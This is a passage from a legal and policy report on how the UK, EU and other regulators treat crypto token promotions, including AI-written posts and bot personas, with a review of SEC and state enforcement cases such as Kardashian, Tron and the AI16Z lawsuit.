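Promotions that reach ordinary buyers must carry a prescribed risk warning. According to Taylor Wessing's *UK rules on promoting cryptoassets*, it begins "Don’t invest unless you’re prepared to lose all the money you invest" and adds that the buyer is unlikely to have protection if something goes wrong. The FCA doesn't allow firms to let a platform's design cut off or hide any of this text, for instance behind a "see more" button. Firms also can't offer bonuses to new customers or to people who refer friends.

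Further rules apply to a direct offer, a promotion that gives the customer a way to invest, such as a "buy" button. A customer who is new to a firm must first see a personalised risk warning, wait at least 24 hours and then confirm that they want to go ahead. The firm must also categorise the customer, and most ordinary customers have to declare that they will keep high-risk investments below 10% of their net assets. The firm must then use an appropriateness test to check whether the customer understands the risks of crypto assets.

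A wait could help in a case like Nodewright's, where the promoter profits from a rush of buyers and sells within hours or days. Someone who has to wait until the next day may see the price collapse before they can buy. But the wait applies once for each firm, not once for each token, so an existing customer of an exchange can buy Nodewright immediately. The appropriateness test covers crypto in general, so a buyer could answer every question correctly and still believe the claim about the 4,000 computers.

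The larger weakness is that a firm has to carry out these steps. If a post links directly to Nodewright's pool, the buyer trades with a program without seeing a warning, answering questions or having to wait, even though posting the link may be a crime.

British law gives buyers a remedy similar to the American right to undo an unregistered sale. Under section 30 of the same Act, a person who makes an investment agreement because of an illegal promotion can generally recover their money, unless a court decides that enforcing the agreement would be fair. Buyers don't have to prove that the promotion was false, but they need somebody to recover the money from, which is a problem when they bought from a pool whose depositor is anonymous.

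### When a post is "in the course of business"

Section 21 doesn't apply to private enthusiasm, such as friends talking in the pub (the FCA's example). But the FCA interprets "in the course of business" to cover any commercial interest, even an indirect one. Influencers who promote a firm without being paid by it are probably still acting in the course of business if they hope to get future work, gain followers so they can charge more for later advertisements, or attract views that the platform pays them for. The size of the audience makes no difference, and the FCA has warned that memes hyping an investment in a Telegram or Reddit group can count.

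None of the FCA's examples concerns a person whose only interest is in the tokens they already own. A holder who mentions Nodewright once to friends is surely outside the restriction, but one who posts about the token fifty times a day from a monetised X account is probably inside it, because the account earns income. The law is uncertain for the many token holders who fall between these two cases.

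Firms are also responsible for the people who promote them. If an influencer shares a referral link for a commission, the FCA may treat the firm as having caused the post, even if the firm had no control over the wording. The FCA tells firms to consider how many affiliates they can monitor. An affiliate that uses an AI model to post hundreds of times a day would quickly produce more posts than a firm could monitor.

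### What changes in Britain in 2027

A full licensing regime for crypto firms is due to begin on 25 October 2027, and the present rules continue until then. Under the new regime, exchanges and other firms that serve British customers will generally need FCA authorisation, and registration under the money-laundering rules will no longer be enough for a firm to promote crypto assets. According to CryptoSlate, the change will also affect some businesses that depend on another firm's approval.

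Section 21 will remain. The new regime will also require disclosure documents for tokens that trade on British platforms and ban market manipulation in those tokens. Britain will then regulate disclosure documents as well as promoters, which will bring its law closer to the European Union's.

### The European Union: a document that nobody approves

The European Union's main crypto law is the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), and its rules on white papers have applied since 30 December 2024. A white paper must cover the project, the technology, the people making the offer and their conflicts of interest, past and future milestones, the planned use of the money, the holder's rights and the risks. It can't make claims about the token's future value, except to warn that the token may lose some or all of its value.

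All this information must be fair, clear and not misleading, with no material omissions. The issuer's managers must state that, to the best of their knowledge, it meets that standard. If somebody other than the issuer, the offeror or an exchange wrote the paper, it must name that person and explain why they wrote it. This rule does not require an issuer to disclose that it used a language model, because a language model is not a person.

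The issuer sends the white paper to a national authority at least 20 working days before publishing it. MiCA doesn't allow the authority to require prior approval of the paper or the advertising, so the first page must state that no authority has approved the paper. The authority can still suspend or ban an offer that appears to break the rules.

The section on technology would do little to test Nodewright's claims. MiCA doesn't require the issuer to commission an audit of its technology, though it would have to report the result if it had. The issuer could state the 90% saving without a published benchmark and wait for someone to show that the figure is misleading. A language model can cover every required subject in minutes, so the managers' statement is the only part of the paper that still takes an honest person any effort.

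### Advertising that must match the paper

Under MiCA, an issuer's marketing must be recognisable as marketing, fair, not misleading, and consistent with the white paper. It can't start before the issuer publishes the white paper. It must also tell readers where to find the white paper and that no authority has reviewed the advertisement.

The consistency rule is useful because an authority can enforce it without an engineer. If Nodewright's white paper describes one rented server and its posts on X advertise 4,000 computers, anyone who compares the two can see the breach. White papers must be in a machine-readable format, so software could make many of these comparisons. The rule catches issuers who are careless or who lie only outside the white paper, but an issuer can satisfy it by putting the same lie in both places, and a language model is good at keeping a story consistent over hundreds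 of posts.

European consumer law covers some of what MiCA leaves out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) note that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics. The directive also bans traders from posing as consumers, as an issuer does when it runs a persona that claims to be a satisfied customer. Under the directive, authorities and courts can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. This power may be more useful for challenging the 90% figure than anything in MiCA.

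### Small offers and missing issuers

MiCA exempts some offers from the white paper requirement, including offers worth no more than €1 million over 12 months and offers to fewer than 150 people in each member state. Buyers in the Nodewright example spent $100,000, so the issuer might not need a white paper. Its advertising would still have to be fair and not misleading, but there would be no white paper to compare it with. The median AI token studied by Shen and colleagues had a total value well below €1 million, which suggests that issuers could sell many AI tokens in offers this small.

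Another exemption covers tokens that give access to a product or service already in operation. An issuer that falsely advertises a working network may appear to need no white paper, although the lie doesn't entitle it to the exemption. An issuer loses both exemptions if it announces that it intends to get the token listed on a trading platform, a promise token promoters often make.

Some tokens, such as Bitcoin, have no identifiable issuer. According to MiCA's preamble, the rules on white papers don't apply to such tokens, but the rules for exchanges and other crypto firms do. Before an exchange admits a token to trading, it must assess whether the token is suitable, including how reliable the technology is and whether the token may be connected with fraud. If an exchange lists a token on its own initiative, it can take on the duty to publish a white paper and the liability for its contents.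 For a token with no known creator, the exchange may be the only party that a buyer or an authority can hold responsible.

The rules are less clear when the creators hide their names. They could argue that the token has no identifiable issuer, which would reward them for hiding. The better reading is that whoever offers the token to the public has the duties of an offeror, whether or not they created it. But an authority still has to find them. If the token trades only in a pool that nobody operates, there is no exchange to assess it either, because MiCA doesn't cover fully decentralised services.

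### What European buyers can recover

A person who buys directly from the issuer generally has 14 days to withdraw and get a refund without giving a reason. This protects buyers from hype better than most disclosures do, because it gives them time to read what sceptics say. The right doesn't cover tokens that were already trading on a platform when the person bought them, or tokens bought from other holders.

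Under MiCA, issuers and their managers are also liable for losses that a misleading white paper causes. They can't exclude this liability by contract, so a disclaimer at the foot of the paper doesn't protect them. But the holder must present evidence that the paper broke the rules and that relying on it affected the decision to buy. Someone who bought because of a post on X and never opened the paper would struggle to show that reliance. MiCA creates no equivalent claim for misleading advertisements, so those buyers must rely on national law.

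### Hidden holdings and market manipulation

MiCA's rules on manipulation apply to everyone, including people who have no connection with the issuer. One rule deals with the conflict of interest at the centre of token promotion. A person manipulates the market if they:

1. take a position in a crypto asset
2. voice an opinion about it in traditional or electronic media
3. profit from the effect of that opinion on the price
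4. did not properly disclose the conflict of interest when they voiced the opinion.

The Nodewright influencer would meet all these conditions by accepting 10 million tokens, praising the project without disclosing them and selling them for $33,300. An unpaid holder who did the same with tokens bought on the market would also meet them, though section 17(b) of the US Securities Act doesn't cover that person. The European rule applies even when the opinion is sincere or correct. It might not cover a statement of fact, such as the report that computers on three continents trained a model, unless an authority could show that the statement conveyed an opinion about the token.

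A separate rule prohibits spreading false or misleading information that is likely to affect the price, if the person knew or ought to have known that it was false. This standard is lower than that of the main US fraud rules. A holder who publishes whatever a chatbot writes about Nodewright could break this rule, since people who publish specific figures from a language model ought to know that the figures may be fabricated. Member states must be able to fine individuals at least €5 million for manipulation.

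These rules apply only to tokens that trade on a regulated platform, or for which someone has requested admission to one. Once an exchange lists Nodewright, the rules also cover trades and posts elsewhere. They probably don't apply while the token trades only in its own pool, even though $100,000 can quadruple the price at that stage.

### Licences, certificates and advance notice

Some countries regulate the person promoting the asset. In Australia, people who recommend financial products, including influencers, may need a financial services licence, as the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) explained in guidance in 2022. IOSCO's *Finfluencers* (2025) quotes ASIC's warning that people who follow an unlicensed influencer may have no recourse if things go wrong. A licence makes the adviser identifiable, and the regulator can revoke it. But an adviser needs one only if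 the token, or the arrangement for buying it, counts as a financial product, a question much like the one US courts decide under the *Howey* test.

Certification is a lighter requirement, which Indonesia adopted for finfluencers in 2026. In September 2023, France's securities regulator and the advertising industry's own standards body launched a training course and certificate covering the rules for communicating investment offers and the products that influencers may not advertise. A certified influencer has less excuse for hiding a payment. However, followers may wrongly think that the certificate enables its holder to tell whether Nodewright's compression method works.

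In 2022, Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, introduced rules requiring advertisers to submit any crypto investment campaign aimed at 100,000 people or more at least ten working days in advance. MiCA has since introduced common European rules on crypto marketing, under which authorities can ask to see advertisements but can't require advertisers to get them approved.

Advance notice is better suited to a campaign with a fixed text and a celebrity than to a promoter who runs 200 accounts with 600 followers each and has a model write new posts every hour. Together the accounts reach 120,000 people, but the regulator would have to discover that they form one campaign, and the promoter would have no final text to submit.

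The legal definitions of an influencer also assume a person with an audience. According to IOSCO, French law covers people and companies that use their fame to promote something for payment, while the Dutch regulator refers to natural persons who discuss investing from their own accounts. Someone who runs many small fake personas has no fame and doesn't speak under their own name. Rules written for influencers may therefore not cover them, though general rules on fraud and advertising still apply.

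A little evidence suggests that clear guidance changes behaviour. After the Dutch regulator explained its rules through a study, a webinar and a video, some finfluencers who wanted to comply adjusted their posts, and one who had used an alias disclosed his identity.

### What IOSCO recommends

Most of the regulators that IOSCO surveyed had no code of conduct specifically for finfluencers and relied on their general rules. A few regulators reported gaps, including firms that operate from abroad, platforms that are slow to remove illegal posts, concealed relationships between influencers and the firms they promote, and general advice sold as education.

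IOSCO proposes that regulators define which finfluencer activities they cover and close any gaps. It encourages them to monitor social media with data analysis, and to consider requiring standard disclaimers and short disclosures of whether the speaker is giving advice and whether someone is paying for it. Firms that hire finfluencers should manage the resulting conflicts of interest. IOSCO also advises investors to check an influencer's credentials and do their own research.

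These are non-binding suggestions that regulators "could consider". Most of them would do more to help people judge a speaker's motives than to help them judge a technical claim. The advice to do independent research is also harder to follow when one model may have written most of the search results for Nodewright.

### Labels on AI-generated text

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places duties on providers, which supply AI systems under their own names, and on deployers, which use them professionally. Three duties in Article 50 could affect token promotion:

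- Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI.
- Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output in a machine-readable way and offer a means of detecting it.
- Deployers must visibly disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. In a July amendment, the European Union allowed providers of systems already on the market to add the machine-readable marks by 2 December 2026, and that period has ended. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though for small firms the lower figure applies.

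Deployers don't have to label text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The publisher should also make public the name and contact details of whoever is responsible, so an anonymous persona could hardly qualify.

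It is uncertain whether Nodewright's white paper needs a label. The Commission treats a listed company's reports to investors as text on a matter of public interest, but not a company's advertisements or product descriptions. A white paper resembles both, but it is closer to an investor report because European law prescribes its contents and buyers are supposed to rely on it.

Even then, a label would rarely appear. The issuer's managers have to state that the paper is fair and not misleading, and if they checked its substance before signing, the exception for human review would probably apply. Otherwise they would need to label the paper as AI-generated, which an issuer is unlikely to do because the label would suggest that the managers had signed without checking.

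The labelling duty does not cover most promotional posts, because the Commission excludes advertising unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. An open advertisement for Nodewright therefore needs no AI label. An advertisement disguised as independent analysis of a new way to train AI might need one, since economic and scientific developments can be matters of public interest, but promoters who disguise their advertisements are also the least likely to comply.

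The duty on systems that interact with people is more promising. The Commission says this duty covers bots on social networks, and it expects AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. The persona that answers sceptics would lose most of its power to persuade if it revealed that it was a bot working for Nodewright's issuer. An operator who builds such a bot for their own use can count as the bot's provider. But the duty doesn't apply if a person copies the model's replies and posts them by hand, because the interaction is no longer direct.

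Machine-readable marks should reach further, because they apply to the output of general chatbots whatever the customer uses it for. A mark on text, though, has to survive copying and rewriting. Article 50 does not require platforms that only host a post to look for marks or display them, although the Commission encourages them to preserve any they find. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Union has also approved a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. The code will mainly guide companies that already intend to comply.

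A label would also not show whether a claim is true, because the false claim about 4,000 computers and the true one about a trained model could carry the same notice.

### The four speakers in Britain and the European Union

| Speaker | British promotion rules | MiCA | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Needs a lawful route, even for true claims | White paper and marketing duties, with exemptions for small offers | May have to label an unreviewed white paper; must disclose bots it builds |
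| Paid influencer | Needs a lawful route, because payment makes the post commercial | Must disclose a holding before profiting from an opinion, if the token is listed | Advertisements mostly exempt |
| Unpaid holder | Unclear, unless the account earns money | Same rule on holdings as the influencer | Usually exempt from labelling as a private user |
| Operator of an automated account | Responsible for posts it causes, if it has a commercial interest | Liable for falsehoods it ought to have recognised, if the token is listed | Must disclose a bot that talks to people, if it counts as the provider |

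The issuer has the most duties under European law, but British rules treat it much like the influencer. In Britain, neither may promote the token without going through a firm that could lose its authorisation or registration. If the issuer hires an agency and lets it decide whether to use AI, the agency, not the issuer, is the deployer under the AI Act. MiCA still requires the issuer to keep its marketing accurate.

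In Europe, an influencer who prominently reveals the 10 million tokens can praise Nodewright and then sell, provided that the claims are not misleading. In Britain, the same disclosure doesn't make an unapproved promotion legal.

Being unpaid protects a holder who promotes a token least under MiCA, because its rules depend on whether the promoter holds the token and profits from it. Under the AI Act, a private person who posts a chatbot's text for non-professional reasons does not have to label it. The European Commission considers an activity professional if it brings a regular economic benefit, so a holder who repeatedly promotes tokens and sells them at a profit could lose that exemption.

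An automated account's duties depend on which of these people operates it. Of the rules here, only the requirement that an agent disclose whom it acts for would let someone reading the account's replies know who that is.

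## Enforcement cases and their results

Regulators have enforced token promotion rules mostly against celebrities who hid that they were paid and people who simply took investors' money. They have seldom had to prove that a technical claim was false, because a hidden payment or a simpler lie was enough. No regulator or court appears to have decided a case on the ground that a machine wrote the promotion. Some of the cases below are still allegations, and in many others the defendant settled without admitting or denying the findings.

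### Undisclosed payments

In November 2018 the SEC brought its first touting cases over token sales, against the boxer Floyd Mayweather Jr. and the music producer DJ Khaled. According to the SEC's *Two Celebrities Charged With Unlawfully Touting Coin Offerings* (2018), Mayweather failed to disclose payments of $100,000 from Centra Tech and $200,000 from two other issuers. He urged his Twitter followers to buy Centra's tokens "before they sell out". Khaled called Centra a "Game changer" and failed to disclose that it had paid him $50,000.

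Kim Kardashian settled a similar charge in October 2022. The SEC (2022) found that she had received $250,000 for one Instagram post about the EMAX token. The post linked to a website that explained how to buy it.

| Promoter | Hidden fees | Fees surrendered, with interest | Penalty | Ban on promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayweather | $300,000 | $314,775 | $300,000 | Three years, all securities |
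| Khaled | $50,000 | $52,725 | $100,000 | Two years, all securities |
| Kardashian | $250,000 | About $260,000 | $1 million | Three years, crypto securities |

The SEC could bring each of these cases without an engineer's help, using evidence of a payment and a post that didn't disclose it. The same evidence would have been enough if a language model had written the post.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much these settlements might deter a promoter who thinks only about money. A promoter caught hiding a fee *F* must give it back and pay a penalty of *k* times *F*. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the promoter expects to keep *F* − *p*(1 + *k*)*F*, which is positive when *p* is below 1/(1 + *k*). Hiding the fee is therefore profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 50% on Mayweather's terms (*k* = 1), 33% on Khaled's (*k* = 2) and 20% on Kardashian's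 (*k* = 4).

This leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the income lost to a ban, which matter much more to a celebrity than to someone who runs fifty anonymous accounts and is also harder to catch.

The Centra Tech case shows the limits of disclosing a fee. The SEC had sued Centra's founders for fraud seven months before the Mayweather case, and one of them, Sohrab Sharma, later received an eight-year prison sentence. They had promoted the token with invented executives and fake partnerships with Visa and Mastercard. If Mayweather had disclosed his $100,000 fee, his followers would have had a reason to doubt his enthusiasm, but they still would not have known about the lies.

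### The Tron celebrities

The largest of the touting cases involved eight celebrities, including Lindsay Lohan, Jake Paul and the rapper Soulja Boy. In March 2023 the SEC (2023) alleged that the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun had arranged payments to them for promoting two tokens, TRX and BTT, and told them to keep the payments secret. Six settled immediately for a total of just over $400,000, or roughly $70,000 each.

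The SEC also accused Sun and his companies of selling unregistered securities, partly through "bounty programs" that gave tokens to people who promoted the project on social media or recruited others to its chat channels. Sun's employees allegedly made more than 600,000 wash trades, in which the same owner is on both sides, making the token look more popular than it is. The SEC said Sun's illegal sales of TRX brought in $31 million.

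Three years later, in March 2026, the SEC (2026) asked the court to approve a settlement in which Rainberry, one of Sun's companies, would pay $10 million over the wash trading without admitting or denying it. The SEC agreed to dismiss every other claim against Sun and his companies, and it separately dropped the touting charge against Soulja Boy. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for March 2026* (2026) notes that the surviving charge requires only negligence, whereas the SEC had originally alleged intentional fraud. The law firm adds that the settlement did not require anyone to give up profits, although the SEC had asked for that.

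The six celebrities who settled quickly paid, but the SEC abandoned its claim against Soulja Boy, who did not settle quickly. Future defendants in touting cases therefore have a reason to delay and hope for a change of administration.

### False claims to use AI

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. The cases were against two investment advisers rather than token issuers. Delphia, a Toronto firm, claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions, in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC (2024) found both firms' claims false. Under the Investment Advisers Act, Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

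Among the settled cases, Delphia's comes closest to a finding on a technical claim. The SEC concluded that the firm did not have the AI and machine-learning capabilities it had advertised from 2019 to 2023. But Delphia was a registered investment adviser, and registered advisers must open their records to SEC examiners. Under the SEC's marketing rule, they also may not advertise a material fact unless they reasonably believe they can substantiate it on demand. Selling a token doesn't make Nodewright's issuer an investment adviser, so the SEC can't use these duties to ask for the test behind the 90% saving or treat the lack of one as a violation.

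The SEC kept pursuing AI washing after the change of administration in 2025. That April, the agency and federal prosecutors in New York filed parallel cases against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. Leiva, Kernisky and Magee (2025), lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe these as the first AI-washing cases under the Trump administration. Saniger had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, but prosecutors alleged that workers overseas completed them by hand.

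No token was involved, but the allegation shows why some AI claims are easier to disprove than others. When people secretly do the work of a machine, there are witnesses and payroll records, but nobody can testify in the same way that a compression method saves 20% instead of the claimed 90%.

### Fake platforms and invented AI tokens

In December 2025 the SEC sued three supposed trading platforms and four investment clubs, with names such as AI Wealth and AI Investment Education Foundation. The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) describes how the alleged scheme worked:

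1. Advertisements on social media, some with deepfake videos of prominent financiers, invited people to join WhatsApp groups.
2. A "professor" and an "assistant" in each group sent out trading tips, which they falsely attributed to AI.
3. They directed members to the platforms, which displayed live prices and growing account balances although no trading took place.
4. Once members trusted the tips, the groups and the platforms sold them new tokens in companies that didn't exist.
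5. When members tried to withdraw their money, the platforms demanded fees and the repayment of fictitious loans.

Most of the losses came from the invented tokens and the fees. Each of the three tokens had an elaborate technical story and a website that described an expert team. The company behind NNET was supposedly combining brain-computer interfaces with humanoid robots. SCT was supposed to pay for a decentralised communication network of low-orbit satellites, and HMB for robots that ran on a blockchain. HMB also had a white paper with a roadmap from first prototype to commercial sales and a breakdown of who would receive the tokens.

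The roadmap and the breakdown resemble disclosures that the SEC now proposes to require under *Regulation Crypto Assets*. The HMB paper shows that a fraudster can supply both for a company that doesn't exist, so a buyer learns little from the fact that a document includes them.

The sales pitch could work on investors who didn't understand the technology. The AI Wealth professor told members that NNET had "a 0 risk advantage" and that an AI program had valued the satellite company at $20 billion. One investor believed a $1 million stake had grown to about $28 million, but the money had gone overseas. The SEC traced losses of $7.4 million in crypto assets from 57 investors and $6.6 million in ordinary currency from 26, though some people may be in both groups.

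The scheme also exploited people's trust in regulators. One platform falsely claimed to have an SEC licence. Another sent investors its registrations as a company and as a money-services business, which were genuine but did not show whether it was honest. Near the end, two platforms announced that an SEC investigation would freeze all accounts for about three years, then offered faster withdrawals for a fee, but no one who paid it got their money out.

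The SEC (2025) charged the platforms under section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5, and the clubs under Rule 10b-5 and the parts of section 17(a) that cover fraudulent schemes. It is seeking injunctions, penalties and, from the platforms, the return of the money. It might recover very little even if it wins on every claim, because all seven defendants are companies that were either dissolved or delinquent in their state filings by the time it sued, and the person who had paid to register three of the clubs was in Beijing.

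In April 2026, a court ordered one of the clubs, AI Investment Education Foundation, to pay $1,182,254 by default in a separate case (SEC, 2026). The club had claimed in an SEC filing to run a private fund from an office in Denver. The business that occupied the office had never heard of the club, and the SEC could find no trace of the fund. The club didn't answer a request for records or defend the lawsuit. The SEC won without having to prove anything about AI trading, because the club couldn't support the statements in its filing.

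### Bitcoin Latinum and Fuller's trading bots

The SEC filed two more fraud cases against individuals in the spring of 2026. The first concerned Bitcoin Latinum, a token for which Donald Basile raised about $16 million from hundreds of investors by selling agreements that promised tokens later. As Orrick's *SEC files complaint alleging $16M fraud in crypto token offering* (2026) explains, investors would receive the tokens only if the issuer declared that it had reached an operational milestone, and the issuer alone could decide when that had happened.

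The SEC (2026) alleges that Basile called the token the "world's first insured digital asset", with up to $1 billion of cover, although no insurer had issued a policy. He also allegedly claimed that an existing trust backed the token's value and that at least 80% of the money would support it. According to the complaint, the trust did not exist and Basile spent millions on himself, including $160,000 on a horse. The SEC charges him with securities fraud under section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5 and seeks the return of the money, plus interest and penalties.

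The second case involves AI hype more directly. From October 2022 to mid-2024, Nathan Fuller, of Cypress, Texas, raised about $12.3 million from some 150 people, according to the SEC (2026). Fuller allegedly told them that proprietary AI bots would profit from small price differences between crypto exchanges, and promised some of them returns of more than 40% to 50% within 30 to 45 days. The SEC alleges that the bots did not work as described, and charged Fuller with fraud and selling unregistered securities.

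The SEC doesn't have to rely on an analysis of the bots' code, because bank records can show where the money went. It alleges that at least $6.2 million of what Fuller raised went on personal expenses and about $5.5 million on payments to other investors, which together make up 95% of the total. Basile's claim about insurance is similarly easy to test by checking whether an insurer issued a policy. The SEC would have had a much harder case if either man had spent the money on engineers who failed to build a working product.

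### State orders

States have acted faster than the SEC against some schemes, though with weaker enforcement tools. In April 2023, California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI) ordered five businesses to stop selling investments that supposedly used AI to trade crypto assets. The DFPI (2023) found that they had sold securities without the state's approval and misled investors.

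Maxpread Technologies showed investors an AI-generated avatar reciting a script and presented it as the company's chief executive. Harvest Keeper hired an actor to play its chief executive. The DFPI treated both as misrepresentations, and the use of AI in one case made no legal difference.

A buyer could have rejected these offers without knowing anything about AI, because the promised returns were implausibly high. Maxpread promised at least 0.6% a day, which would turn $1,000 into almost $8,900 in a year if the investor reinvested the profits. Harvest Keeper promised 4.81% a day, which would turn $1 into about $28 million in the same time.

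The DFPI ordered Maxpread to stop, but the order did not return anyone's money. The DFPI (2023) lists no later action against the company.

New Jersey acted directly against an AI token the following month. TruthGPT Coin supposedly gave its holders access to "Elon Musk AI", a model that could predict prices and detect whether another token was a scam. The New Jersey Bureau of Securities' *Summary Cease and Desist Order* (2023) found that the token's promoters had claimed its price could rise 1,000-fold and had published animated avatars of Musk endorsing it. The order named Horatiu Charlie Caragaceanu, who claimed to live in San Francisco but had a legal address in Bucharest, and two related businesses. Four tokens they had promoted earlier were already worthless.

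The blockchain address that created TruthGPT Coin on 17 February 2023 had created at least eight more tokens by 7 March, some with names that imitated the first, such as BabyTruthGPT. When tokens are this easy to make, an order against a person is much more useful than one against a token.

New Jersey and several other states acted together, and the website came down, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2023). Cari Fais, a state consumer protection official, warned that advertisements for such scams "use technical terminology" and promise high profit with little risk. But TruthGPT Coin traded on PancakeSwap, which uses pools like Nodewright's, and these pools don't close when a website is taken down.

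In June 2026 the Texas State Securities Board (2026) issued an emergency order against BG Wealth Sharing, an affiliated trading platform and two local promoters. They had allegedly offered "zero-risk" returns from algorithmic crypto trading signals, a pitch similar to that of the AI investment clubs.

### The AI16Z lawsuit

Private buyers brought the most important case so far over an AI token with a real market, AI16Z. The token launched on the Solana blockchain in October 2024. Its name alludes to a16z, the short name of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its price peaked at about $2.47 in January 2025, when its total market value was roughly $2.5 billion.

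In April 2026 an investor named Gorka Pikabea sued Eliza Labs, its founder Shaw Walters and others in federal court in New York. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* reports that Pikabea sought to represent everyone who had bought the AI16Z token, later renamed ELIZAOS, since its launch. Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* reports that the complaint alleged the AI project was fake, diverted money to insiders and exaggerated its ties to Andreessen Horowitz. The project had a website, developer documentation and public code, which would have reassured a buyer who looked into it.

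According to Coinlive's summary of the complaint, the central technical allegation was that the project advertised an AI agent that could invest by itself, when people were operating it by hand. The buyers sued for false advertising, unjust enrichment and violations of consumer protection law. None of these claims requires the token to be a security.

Walters settled within four months. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reported in August that the team had used its remaining treasury and other available funds to pay for the settlement. Walters declared the token "dead" but said work on the company's open-source software for AI agents would continue. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the tokens' total value by then at about $305,000, more than 99.9% below the peak.

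Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the agent was autonomous or whether anyone had lied about it. The buyers could recover money only from the project's remaining assets. The software outlasted the token, and Nodewright's network might also outlast its token.

### Machines in the cases

AI-generated material appears in several of these cases, always as a face or a voice. Maxpread used an avatar, TruthGPT Coin used an animated Musk, and the investment clubs used deepfake financiers. In each case, the regulator treated the fake as another lie about who was behind the investment.

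No defendant in these cases said that a language model had made up a technical claim and that nobody had read it before publication. Courts therefore haven't had to decide whether publishing unread output is reckless, or who "makes" a statement that an AI agent posts without approval. Harvest Keeper's use of an actor suggests that regulators will treat a machine no differently from a person when somebody has plainly planned the deception.

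Investigators are also unlikely to notice machine authorship unless it helps them. The SEC can prove that NNET's company did not exist without asking who wrote its website. So the absence of cases that identify machine authorship is weak evidence about how much promotional text language models write.

### Unauthorised promotion

The FCA can prosecute unapproved promotions even if they are truthful, and it has used this power in two international campaigns against finfluencers. In the first, in June 2025, it joined eight other regulators. The FCA arrested three people with help from the police, authorised criminal proceedings against three, and sent seven letters telling people to stop. It also issued 50 public warnings, which it expected to lead to more than 650 takedown requests to social media platforms. Australia's regulator, ASIC, sent warning notices to 18 finfluencers it suspected of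 giving unlicensed advice or promoting high-risk products unlawfully.

Seventeen regulators took part in the second campaign, which began on 20 April 2026. The FCA announced that Aaron Chalmers, a former cast member of the television show *Geordie Shore*, had pleaded guilty and that it had begun prosecuting two other people. It sent four warning letters, issued 34 new public warnings and updated 14 old ones. It also asked platforms to remove 120 accounts.

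The FCA found 1,267 illegal financial advertisements in those accounts, all on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements had reached at least 2,338,372 British accounts. Firms or people already on the FCA's public warning list were responsible for 66% of them.

The 66% figure doesn't establish that warnings fail, because it leaves out everyone who stopped advertising after the FCA listed them. It does show that many listed promoters could still buy or post advertisements that the platforms' own rules prohibit. The platforms could have blocked those 836 advertisements by comparing names with a public list, without evaluating their claims. The remaining third came from names that weren't on the list, and a promoter who can easily create new personas can always advertise under an unlisted name.

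The FCA issued 2,329 warnings in 2025. In the first year after Britain extended its promotion rules to crypto assets, the FCA published about 1,700 crypto alerts and helped take down more than 900 scam websites. Prosecutions are far rarer because each requires an identified defendant and evidence that meets the criminal standard. The figures from the two campaigns cover all kinds of financial promotions, so we can't tell from them how many concerned tokens.

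### What the cases can and cannot measure

Counts of enforcement actions are a poor guide to whether the law deters anyone. The FCA's campaign led to more than 650 takedown requests in 2025 and 120 in 2026. The drop could mean that there were fewer illegal posts, that the FCA had changed how it worked, or that the later figure counts whole accounts. A regulator that doubled its staff would probably open more cases even if promoters were behaving better. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how many illegal promotions there were before and after enforcement, including unreported ones.

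The cases are also a selective sample, because regulators prefer cases they can prove. In most of the cases here, they had something simpler to prove than a claim about the technology.

| Case | Technical or financial claim | Simpler evidence | Time before the authority acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI predicts successful companies | The firm lacked the capability | Less than 15 months after the claims ended |
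| TruthGPT Coin | AI predicts prices and detects scams | False endorsements, no registration | About two months after promotion began |
| AI investment clubs | AI trading tips, robots, satellites | The companies didn't exist | 11 months after the scheme ended |
| Fuller | AI bots exploit price differences | Where the money went | About two years after the scheme ended |
| Bitcoin Latinum | The token is insured and asset-backed | No policy and no trust | More than four years after the sales ended |

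If Nodewright really existed, with one server, some code and an untested figure of 90%, an investigator would have none of this simpler evidence. Its claims could still be unlawful, but the record contains few examples of regulators challenging claims like these. It is unclear whether that is because such claims are rare or because violations are hard to prove.

Delay also limits what enforcement can do. Nodewright's promoter and issuer could sell within days of the first post, while the two federal cases against individuals took years. An injunction in 2026 could not stop sales that had ended in 2021. Fines and returned profits may punish the seller, but buyers benefit only if the authority collects the money and passes it on to them.

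Settlements are weaker evidence than verdicts. Most of the promoters who paid the SEC neither admitted nor denied its findings, so no court tested them. The SEC used to forbid people who settled from publicly denying its allegations. It abandoned that policy in 2026 and won't enforce the promises made in earlier settlements, according to a commentary in Securities Docket's *SEC Alleges Crypto Asset Fraud Scheme Involving "Proprietary AI-Based Trading Bots"*. Promoters who settle can now tell their followers that the SEC was wrong.

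### The change at the SEC since 2025

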